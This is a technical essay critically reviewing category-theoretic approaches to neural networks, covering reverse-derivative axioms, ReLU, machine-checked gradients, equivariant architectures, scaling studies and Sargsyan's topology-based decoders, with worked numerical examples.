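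In the two-layer example from the last section, the weights are 2 and 3 and the network outputs 6 instead of 5. With ε = 0.1, the loss sends back −0.1. The second layer returns −0.2 for its weight and −0.3 for its input, and the first layer returns −0.3 for its weight. Adding these changes to the weights gives 1.7 for the first layer and 2.8 for the second, as before. The second layer now passes the first a change of −0.3 instead of a target of −1.

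Engineers can connect the parts differently to get other methods. Attaching the optimiser to the input and keeping the weights fixed gives "deep dreaming", which alters an image to raise a classifier's score for a class such as "cat". Pairing an optimiser that descends the gradient with one that ascends it can train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them.

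Momentum and Adam, two common optimisers, need a state. Momentum stores its last step s, computes a new step γs + p′ from s and the proposed change p′, and adds the new step to the weights. Adam keeps running averages of the changes and of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them with factors that depend on the step number t. It then divides the first by the square root of the second to scale each weight's update.

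### Mistakes as a test of the framework

The 2021 paper by Cruttwell and colleagues and the longer 2024 version both contain at least four incorrect formulas. The theorems don't depend on these formulas, but the mistakes are a good test of what the framework can detect.

- **Squared error.** The two components of the printed derivative have their signs swapped, so training would push each prediction away from its target. Anyone who derives the formula from subtraction and multiplication using the axioms will find the error.
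- **Adam.** The formula uses the step number t, but the state contains only the two averages. A type checker would reject it. Adding t to the state leaves another error, because the formula stores the corrected averages where Adam should store the raw ones. With a constant gradient and the usual decay of 0.9, the average change is about 5.3 times too large at the second step. A type checker would accept that.
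- **Momentum.** The printed step is −γs + p′, which opposes the previous step. If p′ is always 1 and γ is 0.9, real momentum takes steps of 1, 1.9 and 2.71 and speeds up towards 10. The printed version takes steps of 1, 0.1 and 0.91 and settles near 0.53. It is a valid lens and breaks no axiom.
- **Cross-entropy.** The printed loss simplifies to the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the outputs, whatever the correct label is. The framework would differentiate it perfectly and train a network on a loss that ignores the labels.

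The last two mistakes are in the choice of function, and no theory of differentiation can tell which function somebody meant to write.

Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a Python library that builds networks by composing lenses. They tested it on several tasks, including MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and built the same model in Keras, a widely used deep learning framework. They report "comparable accuracy" on MNIST, without a percentage, and take this to demonstrate that the library is correct. The comparable accuracy is weak evidence, since the halved gradient in the last section reached a lower loss than the correct one. The library also lets a user add a primitive by supplying any function with any backward function, so a primitive with a wrong derivative would still compose with everything else.

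### Learning on Boolean circuits

The axioms don't involve limits, so they also apply where ordinary calculus doesn't. *Reverse Derivative Ascent* (Wilson and Zanasi, 2021) uses them to train Boolean circuits, whose wires carry 0 or 1. Engineers sometimes train an ordinary network and then convert it to a circuit that needs fewer resources to run. Wilson and Zanasi wanted to train the circuit directly. They write it as a polynomial over the integers mod 2, where addition is XOR (so 1 + 1 = 0) and multiplication is AND.

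For an AND gate, f(x, y) = xy and R[f]((x, y), d) = (yd, xd), where d = 1 means the output should flip. Suppose x = 1 and y = 0, so the gate outputs 0, but the right answer is 1. The formula returns (0, 1), which means x should stay the same and y should flip, and this change corrects the output. If x and y are both 0, the formula returns (0, 0) and training stalls, although flipping both bits would correct the output.

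XOR has a worse problem because its reverse derivative is (d, d), which means a wrong output flips both input bits. If both inputs are weights that start at 0 and the target is 1, the update takes them to (1, 1), whose XOR is still 0. The next update takes them back, so the circuit alternates forever even though the derivative is correct. A smaller step is impossible because a bit can only flip or stay the same. Wilson and Zanasi leave the conditions for convergence to future work. Adding and subtracting are also the same operation mod 2, so gradient ascent and descent are the same, and Cruttwell and colleagues point out that this rules out adversarial training in this setting.

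The experiments were small, and they show that the method can learn easy tasks. On the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers, Wilson and Zanasi rounded every measurement to one bit and trained a lookup table with an entry for each of the 16 possible inputs. Its accuracy was 98.0% on two species but fell to 73.3% on all three, because the rounding left two of the species hard to separate. On MNIST they tried only the digits 0 and 1. The circuit learned a 784-pixel mask, roughly an average 0, and compared each image with it. Its accuracy was 99.2%. Wilson and Zanasi don't mention a held-out test set for any of these figures.

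Boolean functions with this R don't form a reverse differential category, because two circuits that compute the same function can get different derivatives. For a single bit, x² and x are the same function, but the rule for squaring gives 2xd, which is 0 mod 2, while the identity gives d. Polynomials mod 2 do form a reverse differential category, because x² and x are different polynomials.

Wilson and Zanasi work around this with "safe" circuits, in which no AND gate can receive the same input on both wires. They prove that every circuit has a safe equivalent and that equal safe circuits get equal derivatives. However, safety is not compositional, since copying a bit and an AND gate are each safe, but copying a bit and then feeding both copies into an AND gate is not. In the MNIST experiment, the program flipped bits one at a time to see whether the output changed, instead of using the compositional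 derivative.

### ReLU breaks the axioms

Most real networks have the same difficulty because they use ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which has a corner at 0 and so no derivative there. Software must still return a number for the derivative there, and it usually returns 0, the value Cruttwell and colleagues also choose.

For every x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x. If ReLU's slope at 0 is set to 0, the chain rule gives the left side a slope of 0 − 0 × (−1) = 0 at x = 0. The slope of x is 1, so two expressions for the same function get different gradients.

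This affects training. Suppose a network has one weight w, which starts at 0, and its output should be 5. If the output is w, half the squared error has derivative −5, and a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.5. If the program instead writes the output as ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w), the gradient is 0 and w never moves. A compiler that replaced one expression with the other would change whether the network learns, even though both expressions compute the same function.

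Choosing a different slope c at 0 doesn't help. The equation above requires 2c = 1, so c must be ½. But applying ReLU twice gives the same function as applying it once, so the chain rule requires c² = c, and c must be 0 or 1. No number meets both conditions, so no operation can satisfy the axioms on a category of real functions that contains ReLU and ordinary arithmetic.

Cruttwell and colleagues include ReLU by adding it to a presentation, which is a list of primitive operations and the equations between them. By the argument above, this can work only if the list leaves out some true equations about ReLU. The category's maps are then expressions instead of functions, much as polynomials replaced Boolean functions. An auditor can still trust the chain rule, but can't replace one expression with another that computes the same function and assume that training will be unchanged.

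Theories of non-smooth differentiation weaken the claim in other ways. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu, Rival and Yang, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of functions, automatic differentiation computes the true derivative at almost all inputs. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) calls points like w = 0 "artificial critical points" and shows that the usual training methods avoid them with probability one. This helps when weights start at random values, but not when a program starts one at exactly 0.

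### Machine-checked gradients

A proof assistant can check a derivative without reverse differential categories. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a command that returns a derivative, a condition on the input, and a proof that the derivative is right wherever the condition holds. For log(3/x), it returns an expression equal to −1/x, with the conditions x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0. The command handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. One function contained the factor 84 + (−84), which is zero, and its condition required a product with that factor to be nonzero. No input can satisfy this condition, so the proof was valid but useless. An auditor therefore has to read the condition as well as check the proof. The command covers functions of one variable and doesn't yet handle piecewise functions.

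*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to real training code. It proves in Lean that backpropagation computes the transposed derivative for every well-formed graph of operations, provided each operation has its own proof of a correct derivative. The reverse chain rule gives the same step from local to global correctness, but this theorem needs only graphs and ordinary calculus. For ReLU at 0, *TorchLean* proves a pointwise version with explicit side conditions.

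Their theorem is about exact real numbers and does not cover the fast GPU code. Where George and colleagues have only tested that this code agrees with the specification, they record the agreement as an assumption. They also provide an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic that runs inside Lean, but it is slow. One stage of a search for a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in the exact model.

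This line of work is older than the categorical framework. Shahin cites a proof, checked in the Coq proof assistant, that the differentiation tool Odyssée is correct for a subset of Fortran. In 2017, Selsam, Liang and Dill built Certigrad, a system for training models with random components, and proved in Lean that its gradient estimates are correct on average.

Category theory has contributed more to the design of differentiation algorithms and to proofs on paper than to machine-checked proofs. Elliott's *The simple essence of automatic differentiation* (2018) derives an algorithm by requiring differentiation to be a functor and solving the resulting equations. *Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing* (Huot, Staton and Vákár, 2020) treats a language in which functions can take other functions as inputs, where it is less obvious what a derivative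 should be. It uses a universal property to show that, given the derivatives of the basic operations, exactly one structure-preserving translation of programs differentiates everything else, and it proves that translation correct. Wilson has also developed catgrad, a deep learning compiler based on the categorical approach, but this design does not provide a machine-checked proof that the compiler's output is correct.

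### Which bugs this rules out

These results rule out errors in how software combines correct parts into a gradient, such as failing to add the two contributions of a weight that is used twice. TorchLean also rules out wrong derivatives for the operations it has proved, and its types exclude mismatched tensor shapes. But George and colleagues cite studies in which many real failures come from padding, masks, preprocessing and conversion between file formats. If a mask is wrong, a verified system will correctly compute the gradient of the wrong function.

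Assembly bugs matter little to the safety of a network that is already trained. A bound on the network's output with particular weights is true or false regardless of how those weights were found, and a correct gradient can still train a network towards a harmful goal. Assembly bugs can matter more during training. If a bug drops the gradient of a penalty for dangerous steering, the penalty has no effect, but the total loss may still fall because the main task is improving.

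Correct gradients matter most when the safety argument contains a derivative. George and colleagues check controllers using a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that must fall as the system moves. Checking that it falls requires its gradient. Suppose V(x) = x² and the system moves away from 0 at speed |x|. V then rises at the rate 2x², so the system is unstable. A sign error in the gradient would change this rate to −2x², and the checker would wrongly certify the system as stable.

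## Architectures defined by the equations they obey

The axioms in the last section constrain how software computes gradients. In their position paper, Gavranović and colleagues use equations to constrain the network itself. An engineer specifies what must happen to the output when certain operations are applied to the input, then derives the form of the layers from that. Any property obtained this way holds for all weights. They argue that the same definitions cover both equivariant networks and recurrent networks, which process lists and don't come from a symmetry.

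### From a symmetry to an algebra

A two-pixel image has two symmetries, doing nothing (e) and swapping the pixels (s). Swapping twice restores the image, so ss = e. These two operations form a group G = {e, s}, meaning a set of operations that can be combined and undone.

A natural transformation is a uniform way of passing from one functor to another. If F and H are functors between the same two categories, it gives a map α from F(X) to H(X) for every object X. For every map f from X to Y, applying F(f) and then α must give the same result as applying α and then H(f). For example, let F leave every set unchanged, and let H send a set X to G × X, the set of pairs of a group element and an element of X. The maps η(x) = (e, x), which attach the label e, form a natural transformation because applying f to x before or after attaching the label gives (e, f(x)).

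A monad is a functor M from a category to itself with two natural transformations. The unit η goes from X to M(X), the multiplication μ goes from M(M(X)) to M(X), and they obey a unit law and an associative law. For M(X) = G × X, the unit sends x to (e, x), as above, and the multiplication sends (g, (h, x)) to (gh, x). The monad laws then reduce to eg = g = ge and (gh)k = g(hk). This monad describes how the operations combine but not what they do to an image.

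An algebra for the monad supplies that. It is an object A with a map a from M(A) to A, and for the group monad the map must satisfy

a(e, x) = x and a(g, a(h, x)) = a(gh, x).

The rule a(s, (x₁, x₂)) = (x₂, x₁) on pairs of pixels satisfies both equations. The rule a(s, (x₁, x₂)) = (x₂, 0) fails the second, because applying it twice gives (0, 0) instead of the original image. The algebras for this monad are exactly the ways G can act on a set.

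An algebra homomorphism from (A, a) to (B, b) is a map f from A to B with

f(a(g, x)) = b(g, f(x)) for every g and x.

This is the equation for equivariance, so it follows directly from the definitions that a layer is equivariant exactly when it is a homomorphism between algebras for the group's monad. If b leaves every output unchanged, the equation becomes f(a(g, x)) = f(x), which is called invariance. A classifier needs to be invariant if it should answer "cat" wherever the cat is in the picture.

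### Solving the equation for two pixels

Let a linear layer take (x₁, x₂) to (px₁ + qx₂, rx₁ + tx₂). Swapping the input first gives

(qx₁ + px₂, tx₁ + rx₂),

while swapping the output gives

(rx₁ + tx₂, px₁ + qx₂).

These agree for every image only if q = r and p = t. The layer's matrix must therefore have the form [[a, b], [b, a]], with two free weights instead of four, and every matrix of that form works. This is the two-pixel layer used as an example earlier. The equation still allows a = b = 0, so it holds for a layer that erases images as well as for one that sharpens them.

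The reduction in weights grows with the size of the image. For a 28 × 28 image that wraps around at its edges, a general linear layer has 614,656 weights, and one that is equivariant to every shift has 784. Shift-equivariant linear layers are convolutions, which researchers have used since the 1980s.

Gavranović and colleagues also solve the equation for an invariant layer. They write the layer as (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, w₃x₁ + w₄x₂) and correctly derive w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, so the output is (w₁(x₁ + x₂), w₃(x₁ + x₂)). They then wrongly remark that both output pixels are equal and that the layer reduces to a single dot product with (w₁, w₃). They treat the rows of the matrix as its columns. With w₁ = 1 and w₃ = 2, the dot product is 1 for the image (1, 0) and 2 for its swap (0, 1), so an engineer who built the layer from this remark would lose the invariance. No theorem in the paper depends on the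 remark, and a test on one swapped image would catch the error.

### Lists and folds

Every operation in a group has an inverse, but putting an item at the front of a list produces a different list and is not a symmetry. To cover such cases, Gavranović and colleagues use algebras for a plain functor F. Such an algebra consists of an object X and a map from F(X) to X, which doesn't have to satisfy any equations.

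For lists of items from a set A, the functor is F(X) = 1 + A × X. An element of F(X) is either a single marker for "nothing" or a pair of an item and an element of X. An algebra therefore consists of a set X, a starting value r₀ in X, and a function r₁ that takes an item and an element of X and returns an element of X. Lists form an algebra of this kind, with the empty list as the starting value and "put this item at the front" as the function. A homomorphism f from lists to another algebra has to satisfy two equations:

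f(empty list) = r₀

f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

Functional programmers call f a fold. If r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, x) = h + x, then f adds up the list, so f([2, 5, 1]) = 2 + (5 + (1 + 0)) = 8.

Exactly one function satisfies the two equations. The first equation fixes its value on the empty list, and the second then fixes its value on every list of length one, then length two, and so on. In categorical terms, lists are the initial algebra, meaning that there is exactly one homomorphism from them to any other algebra. An auditor can use this universal property much like that of the product. If two programs both satisfy the equations for the same r₀ and r₁, they agree on every list, so the auditor doesn't have to compare them list by list.

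A folding recurrent network is a fold in which r₁ is a small network called the cell and the elements of X are the cell's possible states. For example, with w = 1, u = 0.5 and a starting state of 0, the cell r₁(h, s) = wh + us reads [2, 5, 1] from the right, and its state goes from 0 to 1, then 5.5, then 4.75.

Whatever its weights, the network responds to the part of the list it has already read only through the current state. With the weights above, the lists [1] and [0, 2] both lead to the state 1, so the network will treat them alike whatever items someone adds to the front of both. If an auditor finds two such lists that ought to be handled differently, the fault will persist in every longer list that ends with either of them.

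The fold also makes some guarantees for trained weights easier to prove. Suppose every item lies between −1 and 1. If the state lies between −2 and 2, the next state can't exceed 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 in size. The state starts at 0, so it stays in that range for lists of any length, and checking one cell covers infinitely many inputs. If retraining moves u to 1.1, the argument fails and the state can grow without limit. Programmers have long used this kind of induction and call the range a loop invariant.

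### Sharing weights by copying them

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. When the weights are written explicitly, the left side of the second fold equation takes one set of weights, while the right side takes two, the first to fold the tail and the second to run the cell. The two sides agree when both sets are the same, so the equation holds after a reparametrisation that copies the weights, p ↦ (p, p). Mathematicians call an algebra lax when a specified map relates the two sides of its equations in this way and the sides need not be equal.

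Gavranović and colleagues prove that the weights of such a lax algebra must have copy and discard operations, and that copying the weights and then discarding either copy must return the original. For ordinary sets of weights, only literal duplication meets these conditions. Some networks use a matrix in one layer and its transpose in another. This is a valid reparametrisation, but it isn't the kind of sharing the theorem describes, because discarding the first copy leaves the transpose instead of the original matrix.

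They also want to show that a single cell determines the whole unrolled network, including its shared weights, through a universal property. They check the weight copying directly for the folding network, but only conjecture the general equivalence.

### Where the guarantee fails

Rounding can break even simple symmetries. Suppose a layer on a ring of three pixels replaces each pixel with the sum of all three, adding from left to right. Because floating-point addition isn't associative, shifting the pixels around the ring can change the last digit of the sum, although the exact equation requires the sum to stay the same. This error is usually harmless. *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks with built-in symmetry were equivariant to numerical precision in a test with 1,000 random rotations. A network trained on rotated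 examples (data augmentation) was more consistent than one trained without them, but still had a measurable error.

However, small violations can grow from layer to layer. *VN-Transformer* (2022) adds a small bias that breaks rotational equivariance by a bounded amount, because training on accelerator chips was unstable for points close to the origin. Each later layer can multiply the violation it receives by up to the layer's steepest slope, and then add its own violation. If ten layers each have a steepest slope of 2 and add a violation of one millionth, the violation in the final output is at most about one thousandth.

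Grids cause larger errors. A square grid fits onto itself after a quarter turn but not after a 30-degree turn, so a picture rotated that far has to be resampled. *Trajectory Prediction using Equivariant Continuous Convolution* (2020) warns that the resulting error can undermine the advantages of a network that is equivariant in theory. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) proves that its convolutions have no error on continuous images and bounds the error of the discrete version in terms of the grid spacing.

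A single component outside the constrained part can also destroy the property. ReLU acts on each pixel separately, so it is compatible with swapping pixels. But Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, show that it is incompatible with rotating arrows. Turning the arrow (1, 1) by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), which ReLU sends to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so turning it afterward gives (−1, −1). A common fix is to multiply the whole arrow by a number computed from quantities that rotation doesn't change. An auditor therefore has to check every component, including the nonlinear ones, against the particular symmetry claimed. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that the established theory usually handles only linear layers, one at a time, and they hope theirs will cover larger blocks.

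Another way to get equivariance is canonicalisation, which puts every input into a standard position, applies an ordinary network and then undoes the move. For two pixels, a program could put the larger one first. Suppose the ordinary network adds 1 to the first pixel it receives. The image (1, 0.99) becomes (2, 0.99), and its swap, (0.99, 1), becomes (0.99, 2), as the equation requires. But the two inputs are almost identical, and their outputs are far apart. For the image (1, 1), the program returns (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on how it breaks the tie. Neither output is equivariant, because swapping the pixels leaves the input unchanged but changes the output. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the same problem for a nearly spherical object with a tiny dent that determines its standard orientation. So a program can be equivariant at almost every input and still be extremely sensitive to small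 disturbances.

The equation may also be wrong for the task. Suppose an engineer requires a car's steering angle to reverse when the camera image is mirrored. Traffic keeps to one side of the road, so the real task doesn't have this symmetry. Even in an empty car park, where the symmetry does hold, a perfectly symmetrical view of an obstacle straight ahead is its own mirror image. The steering angle θ must then satisfy θ = −θ, so it is zero for all weights, and the network can't learn to steer around the obstacle, though it may still brake.

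*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this in materials science. The networks predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, and a program moves the atoms until the forces vanish. In one symmetrical arrangement of titanium, an equivariant network must predict zero force, so the program stops there even though the slightest push would make the arrangement collapse. A network without built-in rotational symmetry makes small errors that supply the push, and the atoms settle into a different, locally stable arrangement. This helps a chemist searching for stable structures, but not one who wants to study the original arrangement.

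### Does built-in symmetry pay at scale?

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, had rotational symmetry built in. Its successor AlphaFold 3 (2024) did not, because its developers found that the architecture didn't need it and was simpler without it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later systems for molecules and materials that also leave out the built-in symmetry and rely on data augmentation and large datasets.

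*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections on simulated collisions between rigid objects, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for training. At equal compute, the equivariant model's error was about half as large. The central fits put its advantage at a factor of about 2.3 with the least compute and 1.8 with the most, but the uncertainty is too wide to tell whether the advantage was shrinking. With little data, the equivariant model had a much bigger lead, which data augmentation closed after thousands of passes through the data. The comparison counted idealised operations, and actual training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten.

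Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant networks grew with scale. They trained networks on 34 million molecules and fitted the error to a power of the compute. Ten times the compute cut the error by 28% for a network without rotational constraints (exponent 0.142) and by 33%, 44% and 60% for three equivariant designs (exponents 0.173, 0.255 and 0.403). The ordering was the same when they measured GPU hours. Adding a penalty for violating the symmetry left the unconstrained network's exponent unchanged, and training took about six times as much compute.

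However, this is weaker evidence for the equation than it seems. The three equivariant designs all respect rotations, but their exponents differ far more from one another than the lowest differs from the unconstrained network's exponent. The designs also differ in how much geometric detail they pass between layers and how many atoms they process together. Those features probably explain much of the improvement, though some are practical only because the network handles rotations correctly.

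The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Bigi and colleagues trained a 730-million-parameter model that learns rotational symmetry from data, and it matched the best equivariant models on a standard materials discovery test. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in identifying stable materials, was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the design with the 0.403 exponent in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. On a set of molecular tests, a smaller version had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five, after three times as many passes through the data.

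Even this model has some symmetries built in. Bigi and colleagues estimate that a network would have to see about 20,000 transformed copies of a structure to learn rotational symmetry, which is feasible with a large dataset. Their estimate for reordering 30 neighbouring atoms is 30! (about 3 × 10³²) copies, so they build that symmetry into the architecture, as almost every other designer does.

Learned symmetry has drawbacks that average accuracy doesn't reveal. Bigi and colleagues used their model to relax 256,963 crystal structures and checked whether each kept its original symmetry. At the default tolerance of 0.01 ångströms, 70% did when the model derived forces from an energy, but only 16% did when it predicted forces directly. Loosening the tolerance to 0.1 ångströms raised these figures to 88% and 81%. Averaging the direct predictions over rotations and reflections raised the 16% to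 77% at the 0.01 ångström tolerance.

Averaging can also turn an unconstrained network into an exactly equivariant one if the group is finite. For two pixels, this means running the network on the image and on its swap, swapping the second result back and taking the mean. The matrix [[1, 2], [3, 5]] becomes [[3, 2.5], [2.5, 3]], which has the required form, and the same procedure works for any network, whatever its weights. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that training-time augmentation alone never reached the target error for groups with three or more elements, although the equivariant model did. When averaging was added at test time, the two matched because they were then performing the same computation. Rotations in space form an infinite group, so averaging over a finite set of them usually reduces the equivariance error without eliminating it.

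Other results are also mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025), an equivariant network had lower error than a plain transformer at every size tested. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), a transformer trained to make its internal features respond predictably to rotation improved as it grew, while larger versions trained with augmentation alone did worse than smaller ones. Lippmann and Hamprecht reject both always enforcing equivariance and never enforcing it, and the evidence supports them. Which choice gives better accuracy depends on the data, the symmetry and the quality of the competing design. If an auditor needs the equation to hold on untested inputs, building it in or averaging over a finite group is still much better than hoping that training has produced it.

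### Equivariance without category theory

None of these experiments tests category theory, since engineers can build all of the networks using groups and linear algebra. Cohen and Welling introduced group-equivariant convolutional networks in 2016, eight years before the position paper by Gavranović and colleagues, which recovers them as an example.

Their reply, as mentioned earlier, is that groups can't describe operations that destroy information. Two pixels are enough to see what this adds. Let c copy the first pixel over the second, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, x₁). Nobody can recover x₂ afterwards, so c belongs to no group of symmetries. But doing c twice is the same as doing it once, and the functor M(X) = {e, c} × X is still a monad, with the same definitions of algebra and homomorphism. A linear layer commutes with c exactly when it has the form

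(ax₁, bx₁ + (a − b)x₂).

The general linear layer's four weights have again become two, under a pattern of sharing that no theory of groups would suggest.

The reply is therefore right about scope, but it is a less convincing reason to expect new guarantees, because once someone has written down the equation for c, solving it takes only school algebra. Gavranović and colleagues point out that the group-based approach is practical only where people know how to solve the equivariance equations, and a more general definition doesn't remove that difficulty. Recurrent networks are also much older than this account of them, and the paper credits a 2015 blog post by Christopher Olah with first proposing the link between network architectures and folds. The paper contains no experiments and no new architecture that outperforms an old one. So far, it contributes a common definition for constraints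 that people had handled separately. That definition might later help software construct networks from specifications.

The authors also suggest that networks could be made safer by learning only well-typed functions or "verifiably correct logical argument", which they see as a path to verifiable AI. They mention fairness too, since an architecture can be made invariant to a protected characteristic. For example, the two-pixel method could make a network ignore a recorded field for sex, whatever its weights. But if the data also contain first names, the network can infer sex from those and still satisfy the invariance equation.

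CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, a post written soon after the paper appeared, proposes architectures that would guarantee a system's preferences, so that it would act to bring about or avoid certain states of the world whatever it learned. The post acknowledges that such a system could be only as safe as its world model is accurate. This is a severe limit, because a network that has to learn its world model starts with a random one. The architecture could at most ensure that the system avoids what its model labels as harmful, and an auditor would have to recheck the accuracy of those labels after every retraining.

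## Turning a formal specification into a network

The equations in the last section describe an architecture, but someone still has to solve them and build it. Sargsyan and Nye both try to make that step mechanical. Each gives a recipe for turning every part of a formal task description into part of a network, which should then obey the description whatever its weights. Sargsyan starts from descriptions of geometric spaces, and Nye starts from descriptions of logics.

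### Spaces described by loops and relations

The last section built lists from an empty list and the operation "put this item at the front". Lists are an example of an inductive type, and the empty list and that operation are its constructors. A higher inductive type can also have constructors for paths between its elements and for deformations of one path into another. According to Agda's documentation, Cubical Agda, a mode of the Agda proof assistant, supports these definitions directly. It implements a type theory that Cohen, Coquand, Huber and Mörtberg presented in 2015, according to slides from École Polytechnique.

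Sargsyan uses three spaces, each with one base point and two loops, a and b, that start and end there:

- On the torus, the surface of a doughnut, a goes around one way and b the other. One further constructor deforms "a then b" into "b then a".
- Two circles that touch at a point (a wedge of circles) have no further constructor, so "a then b" and "b then a" are different journeys.
- On the Klein bottle, a one-sided surface, going around b reverses the direction of a. The relation is bab⁻¹ = a⁻¹, where a⁻¹ is a travelled backwards.

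The loops are the generators. A word such as aab stands for a path along them, and two words are equivalent if applying the relations turns one into the other. Only the number of times each letter occurs matters on the torus, while the order also matters on the two circles.

### The compiled decoder

The decoder is the path-drawing network described earlier, which has a small network for each letter and joins the letters' paths end to end. Each letter's network takes a time t between 0 and 1 and returns a point, and its path is forced to wind around the space the right number of times. Each relation gets another network, H(s, t), which traces the path for one side of the relation at s = 0 and the path for the other side at s = 1. Values of s in between give a continuous deformation, or homotopy, from one path to the other. For the Klein bottle, the code uses the equivalent relation ba = a⁻¹b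 because both sides then have two letters.

Under Sargsyan's theorem about this decoder, joining is exact, while equivalent words get outputs that match only up to deformation.

The guarantee about relations holds even if H is untrained. Sargsyan defines each letter's path to start and end at the base point and wind correctly, so, by topology, the two sides of the relation can be deformed into each other. The network H supplies one explicit deformation, which can help the decoder draw better paths.

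A person currently translates the type declaration into a training script, so "compile" also overstates what happens. Sargsyan's long-term vision is software that does this translation.

### What the experiments measured

Sargsyan trained the decoders on every word of up to two letters, which is six words for the torus and the two circles and 16 for the Klein bottle, with 1,000 noisy example loops per word. The tests used words of up to ten letters and three random seeds. The error is the Chamfer distance, which is the average squared distance from each point on one curve to the nearest point on the other, taken in both directions. Sargsyan computes it for each letter's stretch of the path and averages over the letters.

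At ten letters, the errors for two of the spaces were:

| Decoder | Two circles | Klein bottle, relation not needed | Klein bottle, relation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter networks joined end to end | 0.054 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| The same with H | – | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network | 0.297 | – | – |
| Transformer | 0.537 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Separate path for each class of words | – | 1.57 | 1.96 |

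On the torus, the compiled decoders had errors of 0.77 to 0.80, while the other decoders had errors of 1.54 to 2.09. One of the others used attention with position information derived from the torus's group, and it had 585,000 weights, compared with 170,000 for the plain compiled decoder.

The Klein bottle gives the best evidence for the recipe. The compiled decoders did better on long words than the transformer and the decoder with separate paths, even though they finished training with a higher loss (0.920, against 0.851 and 0.831), so their advantage didn't come from fitting the training data better. H helped only on words that needed the relation, as Sargsyan had predicted. The theorem doesn't explain that improvement, because both compiled decoders satisfy it, yet the one without H had almost twice the error on those words. The error per letter was predicted to be constant, but the error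 of the decoder with H fell from 1.43 at two letters, the length it had trained on, to 0.82 at ten.

The errors on the torus are large in absolute terms. With an average squared distance of 0.77, a typical point is about 0.88 from the correct curve, which is more than the 0.8 radius of the torus's tube. The example loops started at random positions, so no single output could have matched them all.

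I think the result for the two circles is the least informative, although it looks the most dramatic. Training minimised the Chamfer distance between whole clouds of points, which ignores the order of the points. The words ab and ba cover the same two circles, so swapping the letters doesn't change the training loss. The test, however, cut each output into stretches and compared each stretch with the letter in the same position. The compiled decoder has the right order built in, while the transformer couldn't learn it from the loss. The transformer's scores fit this explanation. Its training loss was 0.0030, close to the compiled decoder's 0.0023, but its error per letter on two-letter words was already 0.152, against 0.002 for the compiled decoder.

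The transformer may have failed at two letters because it drew nearly the right points but listed them in a different order, which its training loss didn't penalize. Sargsyan takes the failure as proof that the transformer can't represent the structure at all, but this explanation is simpler. Retraining it for twice as long reduced the ten-letter error only from 0.537 to 0.491, but longer training doesn't help if the loss ignores order. A fair comparison would train every decoder with a loss that depends on order.

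### What Cubical Agda checked

Sargsyan formalised four things in Cubical Agda, with settings that forbid unproved assumptions: the torus and its commuting loops, the fact that ab and ba differ on the two circles, the theorem about joining, and the abstract contradiction between joining and mixing. The proofs leave out the Klein bottle's relation, H, and the step from the abstract contradiction to softmax attention. Formalising the Klein bottle's relation would need words with inverses, and formalising H would need a formal treatment of the deformation's two ends.

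The experiments ran separate Python code that resamples to 64 points, which breaks the equation in the final output, as explained earlier. The resampling also changes each letter's share of the path. The letter b takes up half of the list when the outputs for aa and b are joined, but only a third in the output for aab.

Sargsyan measured the effect on the torus by matching points in order and recording the largest distance between the joined outputs and the output for the joined word. This distance was 4.28 for the compiled decoder and 4.05 for the transformer. Sargsyan attributes the gap to resampling, which affects every decoder, and says that joining is exact before that step. This explanation is reasonable, but an auditor who tested the guaranteed equation on the program's final output would find no advantage for the compiled decoder, which has the guarantee.

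### Can attention compose?

Sargsyan's theorem against attention requires both exact joining and exactly equal outputs for equivalent words. A network that draws the same trivial path for every word meets both requirements, so it is a counterexample. If trivial networks are excluded, no architecture can meet both requirements, so the theorem doesn't distinguish attention from the alternatives.

The word aa⁻¹ is equivalent to the empty word, whose path stays at the base point. If equivalent words must get equal outputs, and a word's path must join the paths of its letters in order, then the path for a followed by the path for a⁻¹ must also stay at the base point throughout. The path for a therefore never leaves the base point, and the same is true of every other letter. A decoder that meets both requirements exactly can only output paths that stay at the base point.

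The compiled decoder avoids this only because its theorem requires no more than a match up to deformation. On the torus, Sargsyan's program instead counts the letters and draws all the a's before the b's, so ab and ba get identical outputs. This breaks the rule for joining, because the output for ba should be b's path followed by a's.

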